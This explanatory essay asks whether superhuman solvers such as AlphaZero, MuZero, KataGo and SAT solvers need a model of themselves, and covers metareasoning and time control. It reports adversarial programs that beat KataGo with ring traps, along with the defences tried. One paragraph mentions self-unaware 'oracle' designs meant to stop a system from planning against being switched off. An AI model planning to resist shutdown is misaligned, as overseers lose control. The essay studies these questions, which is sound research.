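# Superhuman problem solvers with no representation of the solver

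## The claim that reasoning requires a self-model, and what would count as one

Computer programs outperform every human at a growing number of intellectual tasks. Chess and Go programs beat world champions. SAT solvers solve logic problems with millions of variables. Other programs predict how a protein folds from its amino acid sequence, or find and check mathematical proofs. All of these programs hold a great deal of information about their subject, but at first sight none of them holds any about itself.

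Some writers take superhuman programs that have no representation of themselves as proof that highly capable reasoning needs no self-model. Others reply that these programs succeed only because their problems don't involve the solver. For example, nothing in the rules of chess concerns the machine that is playing. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms. The solver is the whole running system that produces an answer, including the program, any learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the search procedure. A self-model is any information inside a solver that is about the solver and affects its behaviour. A log of every step of a calculation is about the solver, but it is not a self-model if the program never reads it. The necessity claim is that highly capable reasoning requires an accurate self-model.

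### How these programs work, and what "superhuman" means

Most of the terms come from game-playing programs. A policy is a rule or network that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In a chess position, for example, it might give 60 percent to a knight move, 25 percent to a pawn push and the remaining 15 percent to the other legal moves. A value function is a rule or network that estimates the expected final result from a situation, such as a probable win for White.

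Search means working through possibilities in a systematic order. A SAT solver searches by setting its unknowns to true or false, one after another, and backing up when it hits a contradiction. In games, search is usually look-ahead, which means choosing a move by working out what could follow it. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines of play. No program can examine every line to the end of the game. The policy narrows the search to the moves most worth examining, and the value function scores the positions where the search has to stop.

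Programmers wrote the early value functions by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its own through self-play, in which a system trains on games against copies of itself. After each game, training shifts the value function towards the result and the policy towards the moves the search favoured, and the slightly better network then plays the next games. According to Scientific American, AlphaZero played around 60 million of these games. It then won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

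"Superhuman" has a plain meaning where human players are ranked. Computers have been beating people at chess since IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the best Go players since 2016 (Fortune, 2018). *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for sorting AI systems into levels, reserves the word for systems that outperform 100 percent of humans. It puts AlphaZero, Stockfish and the protein predictor AlphaFold in that class. It puts Deep Blue and AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, one level lower, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, although each had beaten one of the best players alive. In poker, the test is average winnings against professionals over many thousands of hands, because a weak player can get lucky for an evening.

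A person cannot solve an industrial SAT formula by hand, so every working solver is superhuman in the way a calculator is, and it is more informative to compare solvers with each other on the same set of formulas. Morris and colleagues list calculators at level zero, as not AI, so outperforming every person is not enough by itself to earn a place on their scale. They rate AlphaFold above the world's top scientists, but because scientists mostly determine a protein's structure by laboratory experiment rather than guessing it from the sequence, the better measure is how closely a prediction agrees with the experiment. Theorem provers are most naturally compared with mathematicians, and the hardest test, which AI systems have now passed, is to prove a statement that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove.

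### Three strengths of the necessity claim

People who say that reasoning needs a self-model may mean any of three things:

1. Every superhuman performance, at whatever task, needs a self-model.
2. Every general reasoner needs one, though a specialist may do without.
3. Every general reasoner that acts in a world containing it needs one, though a general reasoner that stays outside and only answers questions may not.

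Each version follows from the one above it, so a superhuman program with no self-model would refute the first but not the other two.

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the first version, and a pocket calculator is a counterexample if arithmetic counts as a performance. Some statements come close, though. According to *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a system that acts with intelligence needs "a deep model of its world, with itself in it". Its argument supports only a narrower claim. A system is part of its local universe, so a sufficiently general model of that universe has to represent the system too, including its memory, uncertainty and possible future actions. That is reasonable for a model of the universe, but the argument does not apply to a model of chess.

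The second version depends on what "general" means. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues add that generality has "key prerequisites" in metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Their examples are the ability to learn new tasks and the ability to know when to ask for help. The 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* described such systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Including self-understanding in the definition makes the second version true by definition, but doesn't show whether a system without it could do the same work.

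Burnell and colleagues offer a hypothesis that could turn out false. They draw ten faculties from research on human cognition, including metacognition, and predict that a system with a serious weakness in any one will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They grant that parts of human cognition may not matter in machines, and that empirical work is still needed to connect each faculty to practical performance. They also remark that knowledge of one's own abilities could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. If so, the self is a topic that a general reasoner may be good or bad at, like geography, and it is not obvious why this one should be indispensable. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) suggests only that representing oneself as a subject with a history and a future "may be structurally required" for some forms of general intelligence.

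It is also unclear where generality begins. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" at all, and prefer five levels based on how many kinds of task a system masters. On that view, the second version of the claim is incomplete until its defenders name the level at which a self-model becomes necessary.

The third version has the most carefully worked argument. Standard reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, treats an agent as decoupled, or separate, from the environment it learns about. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that this assumption fails once the environment contains other agents that are trying to predict the first one. To predict them, the agent has to work out what they expect of it, which requires a model of itself.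 They propose instead an embedded agent, which predicts its own actions along with everything else.

Decoupled and embedded agents act differently in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A decoupled agent treats its twin's choice as independent of its own, so it betrays. An embedded agent believes the two choices are linked, because copies behave alike, so it cooperates and ends up better off. This advantage in one family of situations does not prove that an agent without self-prediction must be weak elsewhere. Meulemans and colleagues note that the most impressive results in multi-agent learning so far come from two special cases, purely cooperative tasks and zero-sum games, the latter being games in which one side's gain is the other's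 loss.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that agents able to pursue a wide range of goals must have learned a model of their environment. The claim that reasoning requires a self-model would need a similar result, but this one does not extend to a model of the agent itself.

### The argument from chess, Go and StarCraft

The best-known short statement of the opposing case is Scott Alexander's reply to a blog comment in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021). The commenter, Eugene Norman, had written that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence because "There's no becoming self aware in the algorithms." Alexander said he had no idea what self-awareness is, and doubted that it is an extra ingredient programmers would have to add to their code. As counterexamples, he noted that computers without self-awareness already beat humans at chess, Go and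 StarCraft. He would bet that whatever else a person expects to require self-awareness, "non-self-aware computers can do it too". He also borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who likened asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Proving that no part of a submarine swims would not make the submarine less dangerous.

StarCraft, a video game of armies and bases in which each player sees only part of the map, is the weakest of the three cases the argument generalises from. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar learned by imitating nearly a million games between top-ranked people, and without those games it lost to 19 out of 20 human players on the game's server, according to The Conversation. The version that beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in December 2018 had much faster reflexes. Madan (2020) stresses in *Considerations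 for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* that people cannot match the fine timing of such programs. This makes it hard to tell how much of such a victory came from better reasoning and how much from speed, a problem that chess and Go do not have.

The programs have another limitation, which Alexander partly concedes later. AlphaZero could learn chess, Go and shogi, but it could not learn to invent rockets, because rocketry is not a board game in which a program can play against itself and observe its mistakes. Quanta Magazine (2018) had made a related point that all games, even StarCraft, have a goal that can be stated simply. Alexander also assumes that the programs lack self-awareness without examining how any of them work. That assumption is easy to grant if self-awareness means consciousness, but if it means a self-model in the broad sense, someone has to examine the programs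 to see whether they have one.

By contrast, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in 2020 that a general system that learned from abstract, third-person data might develop a highly sophisticated world-model that omits both the system and its outputs. A sufficiently advanced physics model or language model could be like this, although human intelligence seems tied to a first-person point of view. The suggestion comes from a discussion of what makes a system goal-directed, where the first trait Ngo lists is self-awareness, meaning that a system understands it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It bears directly on the second version of the necessity claim because it concerns a general system, but it is a conjecture with no worked case behind it. Ngo also gives two reasons why it might fail in practice. Training in an open-ended environment rewards planning around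 the effects of one's own actions, and customers will probably pay more for systems that can do this.

Language models have since become a harder example to use. Companies now train them to act as agents, and *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites evidence that such agents can distinguish content they had already stored from content that someone inserted through the prompt. This ability may not amount to a lasting representation of the self. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, behaviour alone cannot distinguish such a representation from statistical patterns in the training text.

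The answer matters for safety because, if the necessity claim is false, developers might build a very powerful system and keep it ignorant of its own nature. The idea behind Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* is that a system that does not represent itself as a machine people can switch off has no basis for planning to stop them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a related design, the Scientist AI, which would only compute the probabilities of answers and would have "no situational awareness and no persistent goals". If the second version of the claim is true, either keeping such a system ignorant of itself will limit its capability, or making it more capable will give it a self-model. If only the third is true, a question-answering system could stay ignorant of itself but an agent could not. Trying to remove every self-model would be a mistake,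 though, because knowing when to ask for help takes some awareness of one's own limits, and Morris and colleagues regard that skill as necessary for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend).

### Six kinds of self-model

An estimate of one's own error rate and a plan to avoid shutdown have little in common beyond the word "self". Information about a solver, inside that solver, comes in at least six kinds:

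1. A record of one's own computation. A SAT solver counts which unknowns figured in its recent dead ends, and tries those next.
2. A forecast of one's own moves. A chess network, while choosing this move, already carries information about the move it will make two turns later.
3. An estimate of one's own accuracy. A protein structure predictor attaches to each part of a structure a score for how far to trust it.
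4. A model of one's own policy as others see it. A poker program keeps track of which hands its betting so far would lead an opponent to suspect.
5. A formal description of one's own program. A theorem prover contains its own proof-checking code as a mathematical object, and proves theorems about it.
6. A self-concept. An office assistant program identifies the server due for maintenance tonight as the one it is running on, and saves its work first.

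A self-concept is the strongest of these. A solver with a self-concept represents itself as one thing in the world, with effects on that world, which is close to what Ngo means by self-awareness. The others can be very simple. A chess program that checks how many seconds it has used has a record of its own computation, but nobody would call it self-aware for that.

Writers who disagree about whether reasoning requires a self-model often have different entries on this list in mind. Much of the metacognition that Burnell and colleagues describe is estimating one's own accuracy and noticing one's own errors. Meulemans and colleagues define embedded agents as agents that start from a forecast of their own actions and use it to work out what others expect of them. Norman may have used "self aware" to mean conscious, which is none of the six. A solver could have all six, and whether it is conscious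 would still be an open question.

### Three questions to ask of a solver

If people wrote the solver's code by hand, someone can read it to find out what the solver represents. For a trained network, researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). In both cases, the answer should name one of the six kinds, because "it models itself" is too vague to test.

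A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses, so finding a self-model does not show that performance depends on it. To test for dependence, researchers can delete the information, or replace it with something false, and measure how much worse the answers get, if at all. A small drop would not support the claim that reasoning requires a self-model. A self-model that makes a solver twice as fast is useful, but it is necessary only if no other design reaches the same level without one.

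Does anything mark the information as being about this solver, or would it serve equally well for any player or program? One test is whether the information would be as useful to a different solver. If a SAT solver's tally of dead ends would help another solver just as much on the same formula, the tally describes the formula at least as much as it describes the solver. In self-play, one network moves for both sides, so it forecasts its own next move and its opponent's by the same rule, and the only difference between the forecasts may be whose turn it is. A language model can likewise store many facts about a model with its own name and use them exactly as it uses facts about any other product. A self-concept includes such a mark by definition, but any of the other five kinds can occur without it.

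## Closed problems: how chess, Go and formal puzzles leave the solver out

Chess is a closed domain, meaning a problem whose states, rules and correct answers one can state in full without mentioning the solver. Each state records where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and the few facts about earlier play that still matter, such as whether a side may castle. The rules list the legal actions in each state, and a transition rule gives the state that follows each action. Every finished state has a result (+1 if White has won, 0 for a draw, −1 if Black has won). Go is also closed, as are formal puzzles such as Sudoku or a SAT formula, which have one player instead of two. Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can check a finished grid without knowing who filled it in.

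The same four things determine the best move. The minimax value of a state is the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there, and one finds it by working backwards from the end of the game:

- In a finished state, the value is the result.
- If White is to move, the value is the highest among the states one legal action away.
- If Black is to move, the value is the lowest among those states.

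A program with a complete table of these values could play perfectly by moving to the best available state. It would not need to know its own speed or its past mistakes. It would need to know whose turn it is, but that is part of the state and is the same whoever is playing. Such tables exist for chess endings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that the tables give the optimal move in all positions with up to six pieces, and in some with seven.

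### Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

In some games a short calculation replaces the table. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winning move from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, a player writes each number in binary and marks each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This operation is called exclusive-or.

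| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move can force a win exactly when the bottom row is not all zeros, and the winning moves are those that make it all zeros. Here only the twos column has an odd number of 1s. Changing that digit in the heap of 3 turns 011 into 001, so reducing 3 to 1 wins. The same change would make either of the other heaps larger, which is illegal, so there is no other winning move.

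The heaps are now 1, 4 and 5, and every column is even. Any reply changes one heap, so it must make at least one column odd. The first player can always make all the columns even again, using only the heap sizes. If the opponent cuts 5 to 2, for example, the first player cuts 4 to 3 and leaves 1, 3 and 2. The opponent therefore faces even columns on every turn, including the last, when the heaps are empty.

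### When computation is limited

Nobody knows a shortcut like this for chess, and a full table would be too large to build. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ states and shogi, or Japanese chess, about 10⁷¹. Every real program therefore approximates and will sometimes make mistakes later in the game. Those mistakes can change which move it should play now.

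Suppose a sacrifice wins with perfect play, but only through a long sequence of exact moves, while a quiet alternative leads to a certain draw. The minimax value of the sacrifice is +1 and that of the quiet move is 0. A program that finds the whole sequence 40 percent of the time, and loses otherwise, can expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from the sacrifice, so it should take the draw. A program that finds the sequence 90 percent of the time can expect +0.8 and should sacrifice. The rules and the minimax values are the same for both programs, but the best practical choice depends on the program and on how much time it has. (A chess clock has a similar effect, since how far it runs down during a move depends on the machine.)

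Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish two levels of mastery. An expert finds the best move in any legal position. A champion needs only to get the best result from the normal starting position, and can often do so by steering the game towards positions it handles well. They compare the champion to a fighter who is superb in open savanna and hopeless in jungle, but can always force the fight into the savanna. A champion benefits from information about its own strengths, but training can supply that information without labelling it as information about the champion.

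### AlphaZero step by step

AlphaZero has a single neural network and a search that consults it. Silver and colleagues describe a cycle of five steps:

1. **Evaluate.** Given a state, the network outputs a policy and a value between −1 and +1. In chess the policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero.
2. **Select.** The search starts at the current position and walks down the tree of positions it has already examined, choosing a move at each one by a formula called PUCT.
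3. **Back up.** On reaching a new position, the search evaluates it once with the network and passes the value back along the path. The sign flips at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Each move on the path keeps the average of all the values that have come back through it.
4. **Play.** After 800 such walks during training, the program picks a move with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it. In matches it plays the most-visited move.
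5. **Learn.** When the game ends, the network trains on the result and on the search's visit counts, which serve as the target for the policy.

PUCT chooses the move *a* in state *s* with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the probability the policy gives it, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves in that state. The coefficient c sets how much weight goes to exploration. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) uses a c that starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. Suppose that after 100 tries one move has P = 0.6, 80 tries and an average of 0.10, while another has P = 0.3, 15 tries and an average of 0.05. Their scores are about 0.19 and 0.28, so the search tries the second move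 next, despite its lower average, because it has been tried far less often.

The visit counts record the program's own computation, so even AlphaZero has the simplest kind of self-model. Traditional chess programs pass the minimax value of the examined positions up the tree, which tends to carry the largest evaluation error up too. AlphaZero averages the evaluations instead, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this lets the neural network's errors cancel out. The designers allowed for these errors, but AlphaZero itself stores no estimate of how large they are.

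In a match reported in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish 8 and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, then the champion shogi program, and 60 of 100 against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind Go program.

### Self-reference without a label

AlphaZero's own play enters its knowledge in two places, and nothing marks it as the program's own in either.

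One is the value function, which is trained on the results of games in which AlphaZero played both sides. It therefore learns to predict the result when AlphaZero plays on from a position, which may differ from the minimax value. If the program keeps failing to win a theoretically won ending, training lowers the value of that ending and the search starts to avoid it. A program could learn in this way to decline the sacrifice in the example above. The value therefore depends partly on how well the program plays, but a low value doesn't show whether the position is bad or the program merely plays it badly.

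Chess programmers have in effect tested whether this information is equally useful to a different solver. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learns from its own games, much as AlphaZero did (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The developers of Stockfish 18 trained its network on Leela's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions. Stockfish has a different network and search, yet these evaluations helped make it the stronger of the two, so most of the information in them must be about chess rather than about Leela.

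A program that learns from its own results can also fail to get started. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, labelling each position by who went on to win. Early in training both sides play badly, so many labels are wrong. With five heaps, the value network eventually told winning positions from losing ones 90 percent of the time. With six it managed a little over 60 percent, and with seven it did no better than chance, although that game has only 645,120 states. The program lacked a fact about Nim, that the exclusive-or of the heap sizes determines which positions are winning. Zhou and Riis mainly blame the difficulty neural networks have in learning whether a count is odd or even, which wrong labels make worse.

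The other place is the model of the opponent, whose moves the search predicts with the program's own policy and value function. This is correct in self-play, but it is an assumption against anyone else, and no variable in the program records it. With unlimited search the assumption would be harmless, because this kind of search converges on the minimax value, as Schrittwieser and colleagues note. With limited search, the program explores little of what follows from replies it would be unlikely to play itself.

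Self-play is much older than AlphaZero. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the magazine that self-play is appealing because whenever one side discovers something, its opponent immediately uses it too. But this doesn't protect against a weakness that neither side discovers.

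### MuZero

AlphaZero learned how to play but was given the rules. Its search used them to compute the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, the successor that Schrittwieser and colleagues built, uses a learned model instead of the rules for all three. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, another updates that list for each imagined move, and a third uses the list to compute a policy and a value. MuZero is given the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the imagined ones. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero was not designed.

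Chess is just as closed when a program has to learn the rules, because the correct answers stay the same. Learning the rules does change what the program's model contains. MuZero's internal numbers don't have to match a real board. They are trained only to predict the reward, the value and the policy that MuZero's own search produced at each of the next five moves. The model is therefore trained partly to forecast the program's own choices, though these aren't labeled as its own. Researchers have used probes to study the separate question of what such networks represent internally.

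### Engine strength in 2026

Chess programs have improved a great deal since AlphaZero's matches. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, and on the best hardware version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. Its developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap machines. For fast games, Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 470 Elo points above Stockfish 9, released in February 2018. A gap that size predicts that the stronger program will score about 94 percent against the weaker one. Stockfish 19, also released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18.

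Stockfish also won the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in April 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless by 59 points to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

Ratings measure average strength against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) instead examines the worst case for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does.

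Researchers trained a second program, an adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side of the games. Its search dropped the assumption that the opponent was a copy of itself and used KataGo's network instead of its own wherever KataGo was to move. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not see its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing in such positions, that adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness.

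In Go, players capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 percent, though over only 50 games.

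The adversary plays poor Go and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer network. After further training, the adversary began winning again, taking 47 percent of games with a slightly different ring.

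Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, so that the program met a series of new adversaries. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. In each case the researchers then trained new adversaries against the defended program:

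| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these adversaries won by capturing rings. The first got KataGo to give away two stones in a way that later brought a dead group back to life. The defences made attacks harder. Another adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round program when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Any fixed attack was also easy to defend against, but none of the defences held against a newly trained adversary.

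### Missing self-knowledge or missing Go knowledge?

A defender of the necessity claim might say that KataGo lost because it had no representation of its own limits. Its confidence of above 99 percent in a lost position was a bad estimate of its own accuracy. With a reliable warning that it misjudges rings, KataGo could have avoided building them.

Whether a ring of stones is safe depends only on the board, so a perfect player would judge it correctly with no information about itself. Amateurs have beaten the adversary by playing ordinary Go. A warning to the program about its weakness would have been a substitute for knowledge that those amateurs already had. The partial repair also supports this reading, because training on ring positions stopped the original attack without giving the network any information about its own weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail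 to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn, and that is why small changes to the ring defeat the repair.

A lack of self-knowledge is more plausible as an explanation of how the gap arose. With the type of network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. A program that recognised its training games as its own could, in principle, look for positions that its habits never produce. Training against a varied population of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues suggest trying, could also reach such positions and requires no self-model. Neither study gave KataGo a reliable estimate of its own errors, so such an estimate might still help.

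The attacks weaken KataGo as a counterexample to the first version of the necessity claim, that every superhuman performance needs a self-model. If "superhuman" means beating every human, a program that loses to a person using a memorised trick does not qualify. This objection does not apply to chess endgame tables. They give perfect moves in positions that people sometimes misplay, no adversary can beat them from a position that is not already lost, and they contain no information about the program that reads them.

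## Search engines that decide which computation to run next

Metareasoning means deciding which computation to run next and when to stop. Unless it reads its moves from an endgame table, a chess program has to make these decisions because it cannot finish calculating before its time runs out. The best use of its next ten seconds depends on how fast it is and what it has already worked out.

### Treating computations as actions

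*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are likely to improve the final decision. Good wanted to control chess search this way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the theory, most fully in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of a search as a decision, like a move in the game. Each step takes time and helps only if it leads to a better move.

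Hay and colleagues turn this into a decision problem of its own, the metalevel decision process:

- The state is the list of results from all computations so far. These results determine the program's beliefs, including its current estimate of each move's value.
- The available actions are to run one more computation or to stop.
- Each computation costs a fixed amount c. Stopping pays the estimated value of the move that looks best at that point.

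If the program will stop after one more computation, the value of that computation is:

(expected value of the best-looking move afterwards) − (value of the best-looking move now) − c

Suppose move A is worth 0.55, on a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. Move B is worth either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and a program can run a computation that reveals which, at a penalty of 0.01. B is worth 0.5 on average, so a program that stops now plays A, for an expected value of 0.55. If it runs the computation first, it plays B when B is worth 0.7 and A otherwise, which raises the expected value to (0.7 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.625 before the penalty. Subtracting the penalty from the gain of 0.075 gives the computation a value of 0.065, so the program should run it.

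The uncertainty about B matters here only because it could change the choice. If A were worth 0.75, the same computation would reveal as much about B, but the program would play A either way, so the value of computing would be −0.01.

Hay and colleagues also proved that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. In the example, that limit is 0.075 / 0.01 = 7.5 computations, even if B's value took many noisy computations to settle. A single decision can still take far more if the evidence keeps cancelling out.

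### Why looking one computation ahead often gives zero

The formula above is the one-step, or myopic, approximation because it assumes that the next computation will be the last. Russell and Wefald built a program on this assumption but also showed that it is "untenable in general".

To see why, suppose A's win rate is known to be 70 percent and the program has no information about B, so every win rate for B is equally likely. Each computation plays one simulated game after B. By a standard formula, B's estimated win rate after w wins in n games is (w + 1) / (n + 2). This estimate starts at 1/2, and a single win raises it only to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. One game cannot change the choice, so the one-step benefit is zero and the program stops.

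Two wins in a row would raise the estimate for B to 3/4, and switching to B would then gain 0.05. The probability of two wins is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, because a first win makes a second more likely. The expected gain from playing both games is therefore about 0.017. If each game uses computing time worth 0.001, the program stopped too early.

This happens often in Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by averaging the results of many simulated continuations. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, point out that one more simulation often cannot change the leading move, whatever its result. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues, so the rule may stop too early but never too late.

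Their remedy considers any number of further computations, provided they all concern the same move. In tests with 25 options, it clearly beat the one-step rule. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), Callaway, Gul and colleagues instead had a program learn how to weigh the one-step value, the value of perfect information and the penalty for computing. On a task of deciding when to stop gathering evidence, the learned rule came within about 5 percent of the best possible policy. It beat the one-step rule by 7 to 36 percent wherever more than one observation was worthwhile.

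Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, add that future computations can change the value of a move made now. They imagine two rooms, one with two boxes and one with five, where each box holds an unknown sum of money. Someone who must pick a room and then open one box blindly has no reason to prefer either room, but someone who can look inside the boxes after entering should choose the room with five. Similarly, a move that leads to many options is worth more to a program that will have time to examine them.

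### Measured gains in Othello and Go

The first tests were in Othello. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from 1990, describes a program that keeps running the computation with the highest net value until no computation has positive net value. Its opponent used the same evaluation function with alpha-beta search, which examines every line to a fixed depth except those that cannot affect the choice. Against alpha-beta search at a depth of six moves, the metareasoning program won six of eight games while examining about 76,000 positions, about a sixtieth of its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to establish which program was stronger.

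Hay and colleagues applied the idea to Monte Carlo tree search in Go. The standard rule was UCT, a forerunner of AlphaZero's PUCT with a similar bonus for rarely tried moves. UCT comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every pull wins or loses money. In a search, simulated games take the same computation whether they go well or badly, and only the move finally played affects the real game. UCT therefore spends too many simulations on moves that already look good, and it has no rule for stopping.

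The new program kept UCT deeper in the tree but chose the first move of each simulation by its estimated value of information. Because nobody knows the distribution of results in advance, the program uses an upper bound. For a move other than the leader, the bound per simulation is:

2(1 − L) / n × exp(−1.37 (L − M)² n)

L is the leader's average result, M is the other move's average and n is the number of simulations that move has had. Suppose the leader averages 0.6 and the other move averages 0.5. The bound is about 0.002 after 100 simulations of the other move and about one billionth after 1,000. When the bound for every move falls below a set threshold, the program stops and saves its remaining simulations for later moves.

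The researchers built this into Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against the original UCT version on a 9×9 board. With 10,000 simulations per move and the cost parameter set to one millionth, the new version won 64 percent of games, an advantage of about 100 Elo points. They chose that setting after trying several values in such games, so the result may slightly overstate the gain. The gain was smaller with few simulations per move, because stopping early then led to poor moves. It was also smaller with many, because saving some for later added little.

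### Information gain and decision value

A simpler policy would be to run whichever computation has the highest information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about some target, such as which move is best. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves when the two policies agree. Information gain equals the one-step value of computing, ignoring the resources the computation uses, if the program's final task is to state probabilities and its penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

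A game-playing program instead has to choose a move, and its loss is the difference in value between that move and the best one. For this task, information gain can rank one computation above another that is arbitrarily many times more valuable. Tuisov's proof uses two independent yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answer to the first is equally likely to be yes or no, and a mistake loses 0.01. The answer to the second is yes with a probability of 10 percent, and a mistake loses 1. Settling the first question yields one bit of information, and settling the second yields about 0.47 bits, so information gain favors the first. But guessing loses 0.005 on average on the first question and 0.1 on the second, so settling the second is 20 times as valuable. This ratio grows without limit as the loss from a mistake on the first question shrinks toward zero.

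Tuisov also proves that if the loss depends only on the target, a computation with low information gain has low one-step value. That value is at most the largest possible loss times √(I/2), where I is the information gain in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A computation that yields 0.0002 nats can therefore save at most 1 percent of the largest possible loss. A computation with high information gain can still have low one-step value.

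To use its time well, a game-playing program must therefore measure its own uncertainty and also estimate which results would change its move, which means forecasting its own choice. Calculating the exact value of a computation, including all the computations that might follow it, is generally as hard as the original search problem. Tuisov derives UCT as a shortcut that considers the choice at each position in the tree separately and replaces expected improvement with an optimistic estimate, so the program no longer forecasts the move it will finally play.

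### How chess engines manage their time

Strong chess engines do not calculate the value of computation either. They use short rules with constants that developers tune in test games. Stockfish searches in rounds, each deeper than the last. After each round, a 2025 version of the Stockfish source code multiplies a basic time allowance by three factors:

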